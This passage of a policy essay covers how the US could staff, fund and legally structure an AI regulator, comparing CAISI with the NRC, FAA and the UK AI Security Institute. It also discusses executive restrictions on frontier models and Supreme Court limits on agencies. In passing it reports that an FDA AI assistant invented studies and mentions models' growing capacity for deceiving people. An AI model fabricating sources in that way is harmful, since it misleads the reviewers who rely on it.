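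### Secrets, stolen copies and friendly inspectors

Companies will object that inspectors could expose their trade secrets. The government already holds drug makers' manufacturing methods and banks' private records, and a federal employee who leaks a trade secret can lose the job and spend up to a year in prison. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the government may owe a company compensation if it discloses pesticide data it had promised to keep confidential. AI secrets are harder to contain because some are so short that an evaluator who learned an important training trick at OpenAI could explain it to Google in one conversation.

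Copies of model weights held by the regulator would be a greater danger. In 2017 hackers published break-in tools they had stolen from the NSA, and within weeks other attackers used one of them to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. An AI agency should therefore avoid collecting companies' weights, which it would rarely need because evaluators can run most tests on the companies' own computers. For tests that use classified questions about weapons, the agency and the company could share a sealed facility that neither could enter alone. The agency would still have to protect its reports.

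Inspectors can also grow too close to the people they inspect. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs in 2011 and fired her the next year. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, including one in which a supervisor called a Goldman deal "legal but shady". The recordings suggested that her colleagues were reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed denied her claims, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. But a confidential review had warned the New York Fed in 2009 that its staff deferred too much to banks.

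Federal law bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave the government, from working for a bank they recently oversaw. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long limited how many years its resident inspectors spend at one plant. An AI agency should copy the job restriction, but rotation would create a problem that nuclear plants do not have, because each transfer among the five leading developers would send an inspector to a direct competitor with what he or she had learned. The agency could instead keep a small team at each company and send separate visiting teams, who do not deal with the company's staff every day, to decide whether a model passes.

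## Does government have the staff, money and authority?

Putting ten inspectors at each of the five leading AI developers and assigning another ten to check each company's models would take 100 people. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, probably has about a third as many. It cannot order a company to do anything, and its budget of about $15 million a year is less than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends in a week.

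### Seven agencies compared

The railroad figures below come from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, and most of the aviation figures from the FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. The NRC puts its fiscal 2026 budget at $971.5 million. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less*, the NRC has asked for 2,606 full-time staff in 2027, a 7 percent cut, so it has about 2,800 now. The figures for the drug center, the British and European bodies and the FAA safety office's budget are approximate, and some date from 2024 or 2025.

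| Body | Staff | Yearly budget | Who pays | What it oversees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Railroad Administration | 1,010, including 667 in its safety office | $265 million for safety and operations | Taxpayers | Roughly 800 railroads |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | $972 million | Mostly the companies it licenses | More than 90 power reactors, and other users of radioactive material |
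| FDA drug center | Roughly 6,000 before job cuts in 2025 | More than $2 billion | Mostly drug companies | More than 20,000 approved prescription products |
| FAA safety office | 7,477 | Roughly $1.8 billion | Mostly taxes on air travel | 7,066 certified air operators and 1,312 manufacturers |
| CAISI | About 33 (estimate) | About $15 million | Taxpayers | At least five developers, by agreement |
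| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | About £66 million ($88 million) | Taxpayers | Leading developers, by agreement |
| EU AI Office | More than 125, only some of them on frontier AI | €46.5 million in start-up funds | The EU budget | Every general-purpose model on the EU market |

Dividing staff by the number of companies or reactors gives odd results. The NRC has about 30 people for each power reactor, while the railroad agency has less than one safety employee per railroad. CAISI has six or seven people for each leading developer, so by this measure it is better staffed than the railroad agency.

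The ratios are misleading partly because the agencies do different shares of the work themselves. Railroads carry out most of their own inspections. The FAA's safety office authorizes 8,452 outsiders, called designees, to act for it, and they outnumber its own employees. The ratios also depend on the unit counted, since a handful of railroads carry most American freight and one AI developer may be running dozens of versions of its models.

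Each of the four established regulators has hundreds or thousands of people working on safety, while CAISI is closer in size to a university laboratory. But these totals can't be used to estimate how many people an AI regulator would need, because that depends on the duties Congress gives it. CAISI is most fairly compared with the British institute, because both test many of the same models and neither has the power to stop a release.

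The older regulators are shrinking too. Between fiscal 2025 and 2026, the railroad agency lost 9 percent of its staff and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration lost 23 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Transportation FY2027 Funding Request* (2026). Any prediction that Washington will quickly build a large AI agency needs to explain why that agency would be an exception.

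### CAISI's difficult year

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST's probationary employees expected to lose their jobs, which would gut the new institute. NIST later reported that its total staff had fallen by about 420. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, and NIST (2025) described it as the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government.

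In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI and pushed him out after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight* counts Fall as the third head of AI testing to leave in about a year. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, Raman, who runs NIST, then also became CAISI's acting director. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

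CAISI also became more secretive. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. In August members of Congress began asking why.

That fall the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October CNA relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said the move was necessary because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move brings the center closer to the president's advisers, but Kratsios's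 office has a budget of only $8 million a year, according to the House Science Committee (2026).

Some people think working closely with the White House will give CAISI more influence, because its findings had little effect on the government's decisions in the summer and officials who work beside the president's advisers are harder to ignore. Critics quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, adds that treating model safety as a national security matter makes secrecy easier to justify.

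Both sides have a point, but the critics' worry is more serious as long as CAISI cannot publish its findings. If its testers found that a model was dangerous and the White House let the company release it anyway, Congress and the public might never know.

### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The Associated Press puts the funding gap at eightfold because it counts only the $10 million Congress gives CAISI each year and leaves out a temporary loan from a federal technology fund.

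The British institute seems to get more done with the money. The safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. This is imperfect evidence, since companies choose what to report and CAISI may have shared some findings privately. But Transformer also finds that the institute has more influence within its government than CAISI has within its own, partly through its work with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

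The British institute is also close to political leaders. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Yet it continues to publish research that embarrasses AI companies. Government testers can therefore be close to political leaders and still publish.

### How much would be enough?

In an April letter, House members (2026) asked for full funding of NIST's AI work. They put NIST's budget at $1.85 billion, of which CAISI gets about half of 1 percent. The loan adds $10 million over two years, bringing CAISI's 2026 funding to about $15 million.

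IFP, a Washington think tank, has estimated what it would cost CAISI to do everything the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan asks of it. IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each employee, including benefits and office costs. It adds 10 percent for other overhead, then another 18 percent of the new total for contractors and computing:

*$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000 per employee*

Dividing by that figure gives the approximate staff that each proposed budget would support:

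| Yearly budget | Source | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | CAISI's funding in 2026 | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill to make CAISI permanent | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's minimum | 57 |
| $27 million | President Trump's request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for the full list of tasks | 185 |
| $100 million | Representative Jay Obernolte's target | 220 |

Obernolte sponsored the $20 million bill but thinks CAISI will need about five times as much, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He offered an amendment to provide $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. According to Transformer, another reason was that House rules capped the bill at $20 million. Kratsios told the same committee that CAISI could use more resources, and the committee's senior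 Democrat said she would have supported the larger sum.

The $84 million estimate is probably too low for a regulator. It covers testing, research and work on standards, but not resident inspectors or the lawyers who would defend an order in court. IFP also assumes that a set of tests can last for many years without major changes. That would be optimistic even for a technology that changed more slowly, and Demis Hassabis expects to update his proposed tests every few months.

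IFP's most striking comparison overstates the funding gap between the United States and Britain. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. But testing a model costs about the same however large the government is, and a budget near $100 million would give CAISI slightly more money than the British institute has.

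### Hiring people who could work at OpenAI

According to IFP's 2025 figures, the standard federal pay scale in Washington stops at about $195,000 a year, while Thomas estimates that good AI engineers earn about $1 million. Kratsios told Congress that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more elsewhere.

But pay cannot fully explain why CAISI is so small. The British institute has built a much larger team while advertising senior research jobs at up to about £145,000, close to the American ceiling. That salary is more competitive in London, where pay is generally lower than in San Francisco. Still, some experts will accept a large pay cut to work at CAISI. It employs some excellent people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's research on aligning language models. More might join if CAISI had a permanent director and could publish their work.

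Congress has let other regulators pay more than standard federal salaries. A 2016 law lets the FDA pay some scientists as much as the president's salary of $400,000, and the agencies that supervise banks and stock markets have their own pay scales. Similar rules would help an AI agency, though $400,000 is less than half of what a company might offer.

Another remedy is the tour of duty, in which an expert joins the government for a year or two. Kratsios favors this, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites guest researchers as well as ordinary applicants. OpenAI has suggested copying the quick hiring rules that the Commerce Department used for its semiconductor program. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that those rules speed up hiring but do nothing about pay.

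Short tours in government suit AI better than most fields because knowledge of how to build models goes out of date quickly. But someone who plans to return to industry has a reason not to offend a future employer. The usual remedy is recusal, or staying out of decisions that involve a company where you have an interest. With five leading developers, a tester who came from OpenAI and hopes to work at Anthropic could examine models from only three of them.

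Burns's removal shows why these rules should be public and settled in advance. A clear policy could have barred a recent Anthropic employee from the job, or let him take it but kept him away from Anthropic's models. Instead he lost a powerful post after four days, and other researchers learned that their last employer might count against them if that company had a dispute with the White House.

Fees could make funding more dependable. The law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget, excluding certain work, from the industry, according to the agency's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026*. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) puts the total to be recovered at $819.7 million. About $189 million would come from charges for specific services, such as reviewing an application, and $630 million from annual charges. If five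 AI developers shared a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $20 million.

A compulsory fee is safer than a voluntary contribution because a company that dislikes a finding can't stop paying it. IFP also supports a foundation that would let companies and charities pay for some of NIST's work. That money would be useful for training and fellowships, but it should not fund tests of a donor's own models. Fees don't free an agency from politics, since Congress still decides how much the NRC may spend.

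Computing is a smaller obstacle than pay, since IFP's full budget includes less than $6 million for it. Secure computers are harder to obtain. Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may involve classified information, so the staff need security clearances and the model must run on a computer approved for that information. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that agencies don't yet have a usable way to share such data with each other.

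AI could make a small staff more productive. Models can write test scenarios, read agents' logs and try to break through a company's security, leaving a few experts to concentrate on the results that look strange. The FDA introduced an AI assistant for its reviewers in 2025, but some of them soon told reporters that it invented studies. An AI regulator would also have to decide which company's model to trust. It should at least not rely on a developer's own model to check that developer's work.

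### Could a small staff be enough?

The best argument against building a large agency is that there are so few companies to oversee, which also weakens the case for delegation. The Postal Regulatory Commission has about 80 people and supervises a much larger organization.

Suppose five developers each release six important models or updates a year, and each review takes four testers six weeks. That makes 30 reviews and 720 tester-weeks of work. If each tester works 45 weeks a year, the agency needs 16 testers. CAISI could nearly handle this workload now.

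The number of testers needed rises quickly as the agency takes on more duties. If it also had to review internal deployments, it might conduct 90 reviews a year and need 48 testers. Companies also tend to release models in response to each other's releases, so five reviews might arrive in the same month and occupy 20 testers at once. The agency would also need people to write rules, investigate incidents and go to court. A few dozen experts could test the leading models well, but they could not also run a licensing system and keep inspectors inside every company.

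Deadlines make a shortage of testers more dangerous. Under a plan that OpenAI published in June, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but a company could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks whether the whole plan is sound depends on this deadline, because the rule would have the least effect when CAISI was busiest. It suggests giving CAISI a short extension instead. That would be better, provided CAISI could not keep extending the deadline.

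### The summer of improvised power

In the summer of 2026 the government showed that it could restrict frontier models without an AI law. An export-control order covering Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, and the White House pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations.

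CAISI was supposed to be the government's expert on such questions, but it played only a minor part in the decisions. It seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with access to the president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access. Politico's list of officials who weighed in on the first response to Mythos included the Treasury and commerce secretaries and several White House aides, but nobody from CAISI.

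The government may have had good reasons to act. Both companies' models had strong hacking abilities, and waiting for Congress to pass a law would have been useless in an emergency. The restrictions also show that the government can act within days when it chooses, much faster than any of the older regulators usually act.

Outsiders could not check the reasons for the order. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic in February, after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The order four months later might have been a response to a dangerous model, a continuation of that dispute, or both. There is no public test report or written standard to settle the question. The government also did not explain why it sent Anthropic a legal order but OpenAI a request.

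These episodes make Haskins's fear of political favoritism more concrete, but they also weaken his case for keeping the federal government out, because it already has power over AI releases and, without a law, can use that power with few limits. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this use of power "presidential regulation" and consider it less accountable and less stable than ordinary rules. A statute could still let officials act quickly through a temporary emergency order, while requiring them to state their evidence, set an end date and defend the order before a judge.

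Reed Hundt, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission in the 1990s and expects to work with the AI industry, argues that AI companies need predictable rules because they are investing tens of billions of dollars. They cannot plan a release if the rules depend on which presidential advisers have influence at the time.

### What the Supreme Court has changed

For much of the 20th century, Congress protected regulators from political pressure by assigning regulation to commissions with members from both parties. The president chose the members but could not dismiss them over policy disagreements. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1935, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission.

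President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the same commission, in March 2025, and she sued. According to Hundt's *An Artificial Intelligence-Focused Telecom Act* (2026), the court's decision in her case means a president can remove any member of such a commission.

Hundt thinks the main loss is cooperation between the parties. Commissioners from the minority party could make trouble for a chairman, so chairmen usually looked for a compromise. He says nearly all of his commission's decisions were unanimous, and he sought agreement partly because courts were less likely to overturn a rule that both parties supported. If a president can dismiss the minority's commissioners, the chairman has less need to persuade them.

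The ruling makes little difference to CAISI, which has always been part of a cabinet department. It matters more to anyone designing a replacement, because a bipartisan commission for AI would no longer be reliably independent. Congress can still require an agency to publish its test results, give reasons for its decisions and follow a fixed procedure. It can also protect ordinary staff from political dismissal, although Hundt warns that senior career officials may lose some of their protection too. A president could still replace the agency's leaders, but these safeguards would make it harder to hide what the new leaders did.

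The Supreme Court has also reduced agencies' freedom to interpret the laws they administer. From 1984, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* in 2024, so judges now decide for themselves what such statutes mean. In a 2022 case about power plants, it had already said that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance.

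Suppose Congress required a license for any "frontier model" but did not define the term. If the agency decided that the term covered a small model with unusual hacking skills, a judge could disagree, and the model would not need a license. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to fill in a definition. The law could let the agency add smaller models by rule if they had certain abilities, much as European officials already can. The wording of the law therefore matters more than it did when Congress created most of the older regulators.

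Penalties may also be harder to impose. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to fine people for fraud, because the accused had a right to a jury. An AI company facing a fine of $10 million a day would probably make the same argument. Congress could avoid much of the uncertainty by having ordinary courts decide large fines from the start, but cases would then take longer.

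Together, the rulings give presidents more control over an agency's leaders and give the agency less room to adapt its rules. This suits AI poorly, because AI rules will need frequent changes and people have to trust that the changes are about safety.

Putting the agency in a different department could also limit conflicts. The Commerce Department exists to promote American business, so its leaders may not welcome a finding that hurts a successful company. Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War Department, according to Transformer. Congress has separated promotion from regulation before, in nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission did both until the mid-1970s, when Congress split the two jobs and gave regulation to the NRC.

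### Eighteen months is a long time

The SAFE AI Act would give its regulator 18 months before most of the rules took effect. That is short by historical standards, since the railroad commission waited almost two decades for real power over rates, but long given how fast AI is developing.

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, using the hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-related tasks. Public models had reached about 27 hours on a newer and harder set. If *m* is the number of months that pass and *d* is the doubling time, the task length grows by this factor:

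*growth = 2^(m/d) = 2^(18/3.6) = 2^5 = 32*

A limit of 27 hours would become 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The result changes a great deal if progress is slower:

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Task length at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 32 times | 864 hours |
| 5 months | 12 times | About 330 hours |
| 7 months | 6 times | About 160 hours |

The first row extends a trend and is not a forecast. Over three years, the same formula gives 1,024-fold growth, to tasks that would take one person more than 13 years, and METR has no way to test a model on work that long. A shortage of chips or money could slow the trend, and AI research done by AI could speed it up.

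The measure is also a poor guide to danger. A model that can handle tasks 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as good at hacking, and it still fails half the tasks at its limit. Most of METR's tasks involve software, where a computer can often check the answer, so progress in biology or in deceiving people may be faster or slower. But even in the slowest row, a model can do a month of skilled work by itself. An agency that spent 18 months preparing tests for the models of late 2026 would probably open with outdated tests.

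Politics adds to the delay. If Congress passed a law in June 2027, an 18-month start-up period would end in December 2028, a month after the next presidential election. The new president would take office in January and, under the Slaughter ruling, could replace the agency's leaders almost at once.

Even 18 months may not be enough. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyberattacks. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies had to report. An AI law that left its main definitions to a new agency could face the same delay.

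Congress could shorten the gap by having the simplest duties take effect the day the law passed. Companies could begin keeping their agents' logs, reporting any break-in to another organization's computers, and giving CAISI's existing staff access to new models. None of this requires a finished theory of AI risk or a large new staff of inspectors. Meanwhile, the agency could hire people and write the harder rules while its testers were already working on current models.
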